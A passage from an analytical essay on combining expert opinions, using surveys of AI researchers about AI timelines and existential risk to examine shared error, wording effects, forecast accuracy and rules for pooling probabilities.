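Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, compared the size of majorities with their accuracy in nine data sets. In one, 40 dermatologists each diagnosed the same 108 skin lesions, and when nearly all of them agreed, they were almost always right. Trivia questions were harder, because many people held the same false belief about some of them. Lee and Lee estimate that a majority on these questions had to reach about 65% before it was as accurate as chance.

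Lee and Lee estimate that even a unanimous crowd would be right only about 82% of the time on American football games and 78% on Australian football games. Among the sports predictions, this figure was lowest for fantasy football, where up to 129 experts chose which of two players would score more points. Most of the 6,335 comparisons produced a very large majority, but these majorities were right only about 60% of the time, and majorities below about 80% did no better than chance.

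The fantasy football experts may have copied one another, as Lee and Lee suspect the Australian pundits did. They may also have agreed without copying. Lee and Lee kept only pairs of players with fairly similar average scores, so the better choice may often have had just a 60% chance of winning. If every expert recognised this, they would all have picked the same player without anyone making a mistake or feeling confident.

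The same thing can happen in a survey about AI. If every researcher gave a 55% chance to good outcomes and 45% to bad ones, 100% of them would be net optimists. A reader who saw only that count would not know that they all considered a bad outcome nearly as likely as a good one.

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a consensus with a few dissenters is often better evidence for non-experts than complete agreement. If 51 of 100 experts accept a theory and virtually all the others then adopt it uncritically, the result is unanimity or close to it, so unanimity is a reason to suspect that this happened. Dellsén's example of such conformity is the early twentieth-century French physicists who followed their eminent colleague René Blondlot in reporting "N-rays", a form of radiation that doesn't exist.

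This argument offers some reassurance about AI researchers, who clearly don't all defer to one view, but it helps less against misleading evidence. In Dietrich and List's model, a large jury with misleading evidence still has a dissenting minority, which is the same size as the minority in a jury with sound evidence.

### A probable gain with a negative expected value

Suppose now that the experts are competent and independent, and most of them correctly judge a good outcome to be more likely than a bad one. The expected value could still be negative. Take an expert who gives a 95% chance to a gain of 1 and a 5% chance to a loss of 1,000. A sign count records an optimist, with a lead of 90 percentage points for the good outcome. The expected value is

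0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −49.05

For this expert, the expected value is negative whenever the loss is more than 19 times as large as the gain. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 10, it is +0.45. Conversely, someone who gives a 60% chance to a loss of 1 and a 40% chance to a gain of 10 counts as a pessimist, although the expected value is +3.4.

The size of the loss relative to the gain depends partly on values, which expertise in machine learning doesn't settle. Two people can agree on every probability and disagree about whether the harm of human extinction would be 10 times or 10,000 times the benefit of a modest improvement in human life, for instance because only one of them counts the people who would otherwise have lived in later centuries.

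The five invented respondents from the first section show how much this matters. In the table below, "on balance good" is worth 1, "neutral" 0 and "on balance bad" −1. Only the values of the two extreme outcomes change.

| Respondent | Extremes worth +10 and −10 | Extremes worth +10 and −100 | Extremes worth +100 and −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.38 | −1.32 | +12.18 |
| B | +1.05 | +1.05 | +10.05 |
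| C | +1.40 | −3.10 | +14.90 |
| D | +1.22 | −9.58 | +12.92 |
| E | −7.25 | −70.25 | −70.25 |
| Share with a positive expected value | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Mean | −0.44 | −16.64 | −4.04 |

Each respondent's probabilities are the same in every column, but the share of respondents with a positive expected value falls from 80% to 20% when an extremely bad outcome is counted as ten times worse, and returns to 80% when an extremely good one is counted as ten times better. The sign count in the first section was also 80%. It subtracted each respondent's bad percentages from their good ones, which is the same as valuing both good outcomes at +1 and both bad ones at −1. Few people would defend those values if "extremely bad" includes extinction. The mean expected value is negative in every column. In the middle column it would be negative even without E, who is nearly certain of disaster, but in the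 first and third it is negative only because of E. Whether one respondent should have that much influence is a separate question.

### Vote counting in meta-analysis

Researchers who review scientific studies have also had to choose between counting and averaging. A meta-analysis averages the effects found in many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. An older method, "vote counting", counts the studies for and against. Conventionally, a study counts in favour only if its result is statistically significant.

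In 1980 the statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed that this form of vote counting can become less reliable as evidence accumulates. In a talk on meta-analysis, Viechtbauer (2016) explains that when studies have a low chance of detecting a true effect (low statistical power), the method fails to find it as the number of studies goes to infinity.

In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) reanalysed 38 papers on whether people who are more aware of their situation perform tasks better. The average correlation was 0.29 and the median study had 24 participants. With an effect and sample of that size, a study has only a 41% chance of a significant result. If ten such studies test the same real effect, the probability that most of them are significant is about 18%. With a hundred studies, it is about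 3%. By Condorcet's theorem, adding studies makes the majority less likely to detect the effect, because each study is more likely to miss it than to find it.

Counting the direction of each study's result, whether or not it is significant, avoids this problem. A study with 24 participants and a true correlation of 0.29 has roughly a 91% chance of finding a positive correlation, so a majority of ten such independent studies would get the direction right more than 99% of the time.

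McKenzie and Brennan (2019) make the same distinction in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the handbook that the medical research organisation Cochrane publishes for its reviewers. They call counts of significant results "unacceptable", but accept counts of the directions of effects when studies report nothing else or measure effects in incompatible ways. They warn that even then, a count gives no information on the size of the effects and ignores differences in the size of the studies. They also point out that reviewers often count votes without realising it by writing phrases such as "the majority of studies".

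A count of net optimists is the acceptable kind of count because it counts directions. But such counts work in medicine partly because separate trials recruit different patients, which makes much of their error independent, although trials can share design flaws. Survey respondents are more like several analysts interpreting the same trial, so they are more likely to share errors.

Shared error also limits what a significance test can show. McKenzie and Brennan suggest a sign test, which checks whether results split more unevenly than chance would explain if there were no effect. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% of about 2,700 people were net optimists, which is nearly 19 standard errors above an even split. Like a small standard error, this is evidence only about the field's opinion, because a shared error could produce the same split even if the true value were zero or negative.

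### When a sign count is useful

Reviewers count the directions of effects when effect sizes are missing or not comparable. *Does opioid therapy enhance quality of life*, a review of treatments for chronic pain, counted directions because the reviewers expected studies to measure quality of life differently and report results incompletely. *A systematic review to determine the effect of strategies*, which looked at ways to sustain programmes that prevent chronic disease, counted directions because it had too few studies for a meta-analysis. The reviewers advise caution in interpreting the result, especially when some of the evidence is stronger than the rest.

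Researchers have no common unit for weighing medical progress against lost jobs or a risk of extinction when they judge AI's overall impact. A survey can ask people whether they expect the benefits to outweigh the harms, all things considered, and let each person apply their own values. Counting the answers then shows the balance of opinion without requiring everyone to mean the same thing by "ten times worse", but it can't show how strongly anyone leans or whether they would agree on what to do.

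A count also limits the influence of extreme answers, which can dominate the mean of a quantity with no upper limit, such as AI's net benefit in dollars. A count alone can refute some claims about opinion, such as that no serious researcher expects AI to do more harm than good.

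## Why experts err together, and the evidence among AI forecasters

A majority or average of expert judgments is weaker evidence when the experts share more error. Broomell and Budescu quote a 1986 comment by P. A. Morris that experts' judgments depend on one another because most experts have access to the same basic information, many have similar training, and they read public reports and discuss each other's views. Surveys can add to the shared error because a field attracts some kinds of people more than others and the wording of a question can push everyone's answers the same way.

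### Sources of shared error

People who use the same data share its errors. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, later reviewed their forecasts. One question asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the current figure, but this relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December that year the total was about $6.4 billion. Anyone who multiplied the survey's figure by an expected growth rate therefore started too low. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

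A shared assumption caused more of the error than the outdated figure did. Many of the respondents who explained their reasoning seemed to expect revenue to double or triple in a year. Even from the correct starting point, tripling would have produced only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Extrapolating earlier growth is a sensible method, but if most forecasters use it, they will be wrong in the same year.

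Experts also influence one another before they answer a survey. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2026) models experts who average their own estimate with those of the colleagues they talk to, then report the result to a decision maker who doesn't know about the conversations. Suppose three experts start with estimates of 1, 5 and 3, which average 3. If the expert who said 5 talks to both of the others, who don't talk to each other, the three report 3, 3 and 4, which average 3.33.

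Communication between experts can make their average much less precise. Suppose 100 equally accurate experts start with independent errors. One talks to all the others, who talk only to that person. The central expert's original estimate then gets almost half the weight in the final average, so the average is only as precise as that of four independent experts. The reports also become more alike, so the standard error calculated from their spread is about a tenth of the average's typical error. This happens even though nobody is biased and each expert combines what they have heard in the best way available to them. Fernandes shows that communication does the least harm when everyone hears from the same number of colleagues. A field in which most people have read the same few prominent researchers is closer to the case with one central expert.

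A survey can count the same opinion several times when respondents adjust their answers to reflect other people's views. Participants in the discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, distinguish an "impression", how likely something seems in one's own judgment, from a "belief", which also takes account of other people's views. One participant thinks the double counting isn't too serious in large groups, because most people give others' views little weight. ESPAI asks respondents how probable they find each outcome, so they could be reporting either impressions or beliefs.

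Selection can give the experts in a field a shared error before anyone surveys them. People who expect AI to achieve little have less reason to make a career of it, and people who consider it too dangerous may leave or never join. The AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. In the 2023 ESPAI, which used the same definition of HLMI, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI only in 2047, and 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The surveys were more than a year apart, so new evidence may explain part of the difference. The remaining difference means that the members of at least one group share a considerable error, and neither group could discover this by recruiting more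 people like its members.

ESPAI respondents show similar differences. In all three published rounds that Grace and colleagues compare, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. In 2023, respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. This could mean that studying the subject reveals real dangers, or that worried people choose to study it.

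### How strongly experts' judgments correlate

Broomell and Budescu's 2009 model separates several causes of agreement. Each expert forms a weighted average of pieces of evidence, or "cues", to which the model adds random noise. Five things then determine how closely two experts agree: the number of cues, the correlation between cues, how unevenly each expert weights them, how similar the two experts' weights are, and how noisy the experts are. If every pair of cues has the same correlation ρ_c, and the two experts are equally noisy and weight the cues equally unevenly, the correlation between their judgments is

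r = [ρ_c + (1−ρ_c) Σwᵢwᵢ′] / {[ρ_c + (1−ρ_c) Σwᵢ²] (1+δ)}

Here wᵢ and wᵢ′ are the two experts' weights for cue i, and each expert's weights add up to 1. The noise ratio δ is the variance of an expert's noise divided by the variance of the judgment without noise.

Suppose there are four cues, δ is 1/9, and an expert gives the cues weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows how closely this expert agrees with a colleague who uses the same weights, and with one who ranks the cues in the reverse order. In the last row, each expert relies on a single cue that the other ignores.

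| How the experts use the evidence | Unrelated cues (ρ_c = 0) | Correlated cues (ρ_c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Opposite ranking | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| One different cue each | 0 | 0.45 |

Two experts who completely disagree about which evidence matters most still reach very similar judgments when the pieces of evidence, or cues, are correlated. Broomell and Budescu find that correlation between cues affects experts' agreement most in most realistic conditions. This probably applies to AI too. Epoch AI notes that scores on several benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) tend to rise together, so researchers who follow different benchmarks may learn much the same thing.

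Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 people who play fantasy baseball and consider themselves experts. The participants estimated the value of unnamed professional players from four or five statistics. Their judgments had an average correlation of 0.61 in the group with the least correlated statistics and 0.88 in the group with the most correlated statistics. The model's predictions were within about 0.08 of the results in all four groups.

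They also list correlations from earlier research. The often-quoted mean of 0.60 comes from work by Ashton and Ashton in the 1980s, in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, all given the same five pieces of information, estimated how many pages it sold. Correlations were higher in sports forecasting (0.84 to 0.97), economic modelling (0.82 to 0.96) and medicine (0.76 to 0.79).

The 0.60 is a correlation between judgments, which is also what Broomell and Budescu's model explains. They list the other figures simply as correlations between experts, without specifying whether these describe judgments or errors. The difference matters because a correlation of 0.6 limits a crowd to the precision of 1.67 independent experts only if it describes errors. Accurate experts agree partly because they are all tracking the truth. If v is the correlation between each expert's judgments and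 the true values, the correlation that remains after removing the influence of the truth is

(r − v²) / (1 − v²)

If each of the *Time* forecasters had a v of 0.77, accuracy alone would account for the entire 0.60 correlation. Among the baseball experts, the average v was 0.66. If v was the same in every group, the correlation left after accounting for accuracy would be about 0.31 in the group that agreed least and 0.79 in the group that agreed most. No matter how many similar experts were added, the first group would be equivalent to at most about 3.2 independent experts, and the second to about 1.3. Broomell and Budescu likewise find little support for the idea that accuracy alone explains why experts agree so closely.

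### When experts agree for conflicting reasons

Experts can also reach the same conclusion while rejecting each other's reasons for it. *False Majorities*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that such a majority should not count. Suppose a third of experts accept conclusion G because of argument A and reject argument B, another third accept G because of B and reject A, and the rest reject both arguments. Two-thirds accept G, but two-thirds also reject A, and two-thirds reject B. According to the essay, contradictory arguments for one conclusion suggest that people are rationalising a position they already held.

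A small calculation supports this. Suppose there is one expert from each group, each argument starts with a 50% chance of being sound, and each expert judges each argument correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Each argument gets one vote for and two against, which lowers its chance of being sound to 30%. The chance that at least one argument is sound falls from 75% to 51%. Someone who hears from all three experts should therefore become less confident in G, even though two of them accept it.

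The reply is that different reasons for a conclusion can together support it even if most experts reject each reason. Suppose one doctor diagnoses a patient with appendicitis, another with a perforated ulcer and a third with indigestion. The first two recommend an immediate operation. If exactly one of the doctors is right, and each is equally likely to be, the patient needs an operation with probability 2/3. The majority's recommendation to operate is therefore sound, even though two of the three doctors reject each serious diagnosis.

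The two cases differ in how much we learn from one expert's rejection of an argument. The doctors disagree about which of three explanations is correct, so evidence against appendicitis makes an ulcer more likely. In the first example, A and B can both be unsound, so a vote against A is not evidence for B. *False Majorities* allows some exceptions. Pharmacists who disagree about what atoms fundamentally are can still count as one group on the effects of a drug, provided they agree about the chemistry and biology. Palaeontologists and geneticists support evolution with different evidence, but neither group generally disputes the other's. Such agreement is especially valuable because people who rely on different evidence are less likely to share an error.

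A count of net optimists groups together people who are optimistic for different reasons. One researcher might expect advanced AI to go well because people will keep it under tight control, and another because it will have good values and won't need much control. If each considers the other's reason naive, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they both accepted the same argument. Respondents to ESPAI's question on long-run impact give only percentages, so we can't tell from their answers how common this is.

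### Why one question cannot reveal its shared error

The shared error b moves every answer to a question by the same amount, so neither the spread of the answers nor their standard error reveals it. Questions with known answers do provide evidence of it. On each one, a large panel's average misses the truth by the shared error plus whatever nobody could have foreseen, because private errors nearly cancel out. Each question yields only one such miss, however many experts take part. If the misses are normally distributed around zero, an estimate of their variance from 10 questions will typically be wrong by 45%, and reducing this to 10% takes 200 questions. The questions also need to be unrelated, because if one surprise, such as unexpectedly fast progress, affects all the answers, 10 questions may provide little more information than one. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When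 There Are Few Data* points out that estimating skill and correlations from a short record introduces further errors, which may be why simple combinations often do better.

Researchers can also measure some shared error before the outcome is known by asking the same question in different ways. Let f₁ and f₂ be the errors that two wordings cause. If the organisers randomly assign the wordings to large groups, the difference between the group averages is f₁ − f₂. Since the best-supported value θ is the same for both groups, at least one average must be wrong by at least half that difference. The error could be larger, because any error common to both wordings cancels out when the averages are subtracted.

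### How wording changes AI timelines

ESPAI asked about timing in two formats. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years. In 2023, the first format led to a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second to the same chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues also found later predictions with the second format in 2016 and 2022.

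One of these averages must therefore be at least 8.5 years away from the date that today's evidence best supports. The published date of 2047 combines both formats. If everyone had received the first, the forecast would have been about 2040, and with the second it would have been about 2057. Turning the answers into a single date involves further choices about fitting and combining curves, which are the subject of Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

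The difference is even larger between HLMI, which concerns every task, and "full automation of labor", which concerns every occupation. An occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Once machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would remain. Yet in the 2023 forecast, the chance of full automation reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years after HLMI. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 forecasts.

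If both questions describe the same event, at least one of the averages is wrong by more than 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't claim to know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a difficult job may have led them to give later dates. Some may also believe that an occupation involves more than its tasks. But the two definitions don't seem different enough to justify a gap of seven decades.

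Respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extrapolating from these answers gives a median of 19 years to human-level performance in that area, which is much closer to the 24 years in the HLMI forecast than to the 93 years for full automation. This doesn't establish that HLMI is the better question, because the same optimism about progress could affect both the extrapolation and the HLMI forecast.

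### The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023

The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those in the previous survey, so wording can't explain the change. The respondents were similar too. The 2023 survey added four publication venues, but respondents who had published at the two original conferences held much the same views as the full sample.

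With a large sample, the average answer is close to θ + b, so a change in the average is roughly the change in θ plus the change in b. The shift could reflect shared learning, since ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. If it changed the best available evidence, θ should have moved, and everyone would have had good reason to revise their answers in the same direction. But the same months also brought two widely publicised open letters on AI safety and the first moves towards regulation, which could have influenced researchers' expectations without telling them much about how fast the technology would improve.

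Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164, before falling to 2116 in 2023. Evidence about one technology is unlikely to fully explain such different movements. The forecast dates for 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a pop song, moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023.

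If the shift was mostly due to learning, the 2022 average was too late, judged by what experts knew just over a year later, and its standard error did not reflect this error. Later progress makes learning the more plausible explanation for at least the direction of the shift.

### How forecasts about AI have turned out

The AI Digest's respondents did fairly well on benchmarks in 2025 and less well on some of AI's effects in the world.

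| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
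| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Private errors mostly average out across 421 respondents, so they explain very little of these misses. The group expected too little progress on Cybench and too much on SWE-bench Verified, and it greatly overestimated public concern. Because the misses go in both directions, they are evidence of shared errors on particular questions more than of a constant bias.

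In a broader review, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most of the errors were in fact in the same direction. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

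Benjamin Todd made his formal forecasts through LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes as including AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and successful forecasters. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the averages for experts, superforecasters and the public, and AI reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people three hours, with 80% reliability, and it did so in April.

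These misses are less independent than they look, because several could have a common cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would continue the faster progress of the previous year or return to the older trend, and many of his predictions lay halfway between the two. He also hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. Mistakes like these affect every benchmark at once, and other forecasters may have made them too.

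The AI Digest's respondents, who mostly expected HLMI soon, were almost exactly right about FrontierMath for 2025. Groups therefore differ in the errors their members share, and the way a group is selected can make one shared error less likely and another more likely. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high, although superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic was already too low by July.

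The clearest test of ESPAI's own forecasts is in mathematics. In 2023, its respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. AI Impacts has since put the results of the December 2024 round online. Todd reports that its more than 1,000 respondents gave a median date of about 2054 for solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The milestone may have come even earlier by ESPAI's definition, which counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year.

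Respondents could have a median date of 2054 and still give a small chance to 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". One event that people thought unlikely would be weak evidence of shared error. The evidence is stronger here because forecasters also underestimated AI performance on FrontierMath, although both misses concern mathematics and may have the same cause.

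Most of ESPAI's other milestones don't yet offer as clear a test. In 2023, the combined forecasts gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, so many of the predicted dates were still in the future in late 2026. Overall, the evidence suggests that forecasters shared a substantial error about the speed of AI progress, especially in mathematics. But it isn't enough to estimate ρ reliably for AI researchers, because too few unrelated questions have known answers and the published medians don't show the individual errors needed.

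### What errors about timing imply for risk

AI researchers expected slower progress in mathematics and programming than occurred, which is a reason to doubt the precision of their other predictions. Both subjects are close to their own work, and they get regular feedback on them. They get no comparable feedback on extinction or humanity's long-run prospects, so there is little reason to expect their shared errors to be smaller there.

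Faster progress raises the risk before a fixed date if the risk depends on advanced AI arriving by then. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it arrives. Ignoring other causes and any delay between arrival and extinction, the risk over those 20 years is 3%. If the chance of arrival is 60% instead, the risk doubles to 6%. Over a century the effect is smaller. A researcher who gives HLMI an 80% chance of arriving within 100 years would put the risk at 8%, and certainty that it will arrive would raise that only to 10%.

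ESPAI's five-outcome question assumes HLMI exists, so the arrival date affects the answer only if it affects what happens afterwards. An earlier date could make the outcome worse by leaving less time for safety research and regulation. But a researcher who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated how much AI could help with that research, and more help would make the outcome better. The timing errors don't show which effect is larger, so they can't justify multiplying everyone's risk estimates by some factor.

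The few forecasts that concern risk more directly are mixed. The median AI Digest respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Events given a 30% chance happen fairly often, but the respondents' written reasons suggest a shared mistake. Many doubted that AI could devise truly novel threats, which was right as far as Epoch AI knows, but they didn't foresee that it could meaningfully help people with little training. Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated the same kind of help. These errors concern what AI makes possible, while the resulting harm also depends on how people use it and how well others prevent misuse.

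Success at short-term forecasting doesn't identify the people with the best long-run estimates either. Among the AI Digest's respondents, those who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The two groups' forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

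## Rules for pooling probabilities when the correlation is unknown

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the error correlation ρ among AI researchers, so anyone who combines their answers into a single probability has to choose a pooling rule without knowing the correlation. The common rules don't use ρ. Each is right only under certain assumptions about what the experts know and how their mistakes are related. When the answers differ widely, the choice of rule can change the result several-fold.

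### The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds

The arithmetic mean and the median use the experts' probabilities as they stand. The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability p into odds, p/(1−p), so that 10% becomes 1 to 9. It is the nth root of the product of all n experts' odds:

pooled odds = [p₁/(1−p₁) × … × pₙ/(1−pₙ)]^(1/n)

Pooling the experts' odds by taking their geometric mean is the same as averaging their log odds, because logarithms turn products into sums. Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds turns them back into a probability.

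Adamczewski illustrates the difference with two pairs of answers. The table adds a third expert, who says 4%, because the median of two answers is the same as their mean.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1%, 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 4%, 10% | 5.0% | 4% | 3.5% |
| 0.1%, 4%, 10% | 4.7% | 4% | 1.6% |

When the lower estimate in the pair falls from 1% to 0.1%, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by two-thirds. With three experts, the same drop in the lowest estimate leaves the median unchanged. An expert who says 0.1% claims to know much more than one who says 1%, and the rules differ mainly in how much weight they give that claim.

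### Arguments for the geometric mean of odds

Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of Epoch AI, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default. His theoretical argument is that if all the experts agree on how strong new evidence is, it shouldn't matter whether they update their probabilities before pooling or update the pooled result. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't.

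Suppose two experts give an event probabilities of 1% and 10%. Both then see evidence that had a 90% chance of appearing if the event is going to happen and a 10% chance otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 9. Their probabilities rise to 8.3% and 50%. Pooling by the geometric mean of odds gives 23% whether they pool or update first. The arithmetic mean gives 34% if they pool first and 29% if they update first. *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew's 2024 guide to the philosophical literature, cites a 1964 theorem which implies that a weighted arithmetic mean is guaranteed to give the same result in either order only if one expert gets all the weight.

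Elkin and Pettigrew aren't convinced that the property is always desirable. They imagine two equally credible people at a horse race. One thinks the horse Sugar probably won yesterday, the other thinks she probably lost, and then a newspaper reports that she won. It seems reasonable to trust the first person more from now on, and updating the mean has that effect. In the numerical example, the expert who said 10% had given the new evidence an 18% chance, and the other had given it 10.8%. The 34% figure is therefore an average of their updated answers, with 62.5% of the weight on the first expert (18 / (18 + 10.8)).

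Sevilla's empirical argument relies mainly on two sets of forecasts. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled the answers of about 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the mean or the median. It was also the most accurate of the three on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with an average squared error of 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. These differences are small, and giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more, reducing the error of the mean to 0.122. Questions on such sites resolve soon enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes, which isn't true of questions about AI's long-run impact.

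One possible explanation for these results comes from the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a LessWrong essay that defends the mean. A participant simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop at different, unknown times. Probabilities tend to drift towards 0 or 1 as news comes in, so the more extreme answers tend to come from the better-informed experts. The geometric mean of odds gives these answers more influence, and it beat the mean across a wide range of settings.

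### Arguments for the mean and the median

The essay's main objection to the geometric mean of odds is that the pooled probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. By symmetry, each event should get a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each of them 32.5%, a total of 97.5%.

Rescaling the results makes them add up to 1, but the answer then depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives the reverse. If they pool geometrically over "rain" and "no rain", the chance of no rain is 50%. If they pool over all three outcomes, it rises to 51.5%. Acting on that figure, they would pay 51 cents for a bet that pays a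 dollar if it stays dry, even though each of them thinks the bet is worth 50 cents.

Pooling with the mean avoids this kind of mistake. If every expert expects one option to be better than another, the mean of their probabilities also favors that option. Weighted means are the only rules for producing a single probability that guarantee this, and the guarantee holds only if the experts value the outcomes in the same way. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two friends who both want to see a film called *Ocean*. One is fairly sure it is a nature documentary and would hate a heist film, while the other is fairly sure it is a heist film and would hate a documentary. Averaging their probabilities gives each kind of film a 50% chance, and neither friend would want to go at those odds. No rule that produces a single probability can rule out such cases. Researchers who welcome advanced AI for incompatible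 reasons could be in the same position.

The mean is also exactly right when one of several models is correct and nobody knows which. If one model gives 0.1%, another gives 10%, and the two are equally likely to be correct, the probability is half of 0.1% plus half of 10%, or 5.05%. Sevilla agrees that the mean is the better choice for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, such as separate forecasts for different routes to advanced AI.

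The appropriate rule often depends on more than the numbers. In the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one participant imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million. The reply applies the same ten numbers to the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine people reason from the length of the sequence, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, so the mean is much closer to the truth.

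Someone who suspects that a few answers are wrong can use the median, which hardly changes however extreme those answers are. The participant who replied to the lottery example recommends something similar for that case. But the median would also hardly reflect the answer of the person who looked up the virus, so it works best when most of the group is roughly right.

The mean and the geometric mean of odds can both give different results depending on whether one pools the overall risk or each step separately. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving this century and a 50% chance of causing extinction if it arrives, and another gives 80% and 5%. Their overall risks are 10% and 4%, and the mean is 7%. Averaging each step separately gives 50% and 27.5%, which multiply to almost 14%. The geometric mean of odds gives 6.4% when applied to the overall risks and 9.3% when applied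 to each step. Surveying experts about each step can therefore produce a much higher estimate than surveying them about the total, even if every respondent answers consistently.

The mean is easy to defend as a description of a group's opinion. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that weighted means can be justified as a fair procedure, but not as a way of reflecting the evidence behind people's opinions. Using the mean as a prediction therefore requires a further argument, such as the one about competing models.

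### What the rules imply about shared evidence

If every expert says 25%, all three rules give 25%. Whether that is right depends on how the experts reached their answers. Suppose two experts start at 50%, and each sees evidence that lowers their probability to 25%, so the evidence favours "no" by 3 to 1. If both saw the same evidence, 25% is right. If they saw independent evidence, the combined evidence favours "no" by 9 to 1, and the right answer is 10%. If they had instead started at 10% and each risen to 25%, independent evidence would justify 50%. No average can give 10% or 50% when both experts say 25%. Getting those answers requires extremizing, and to extremize correctly we need to know where the experts started and how much of their evidence they share.

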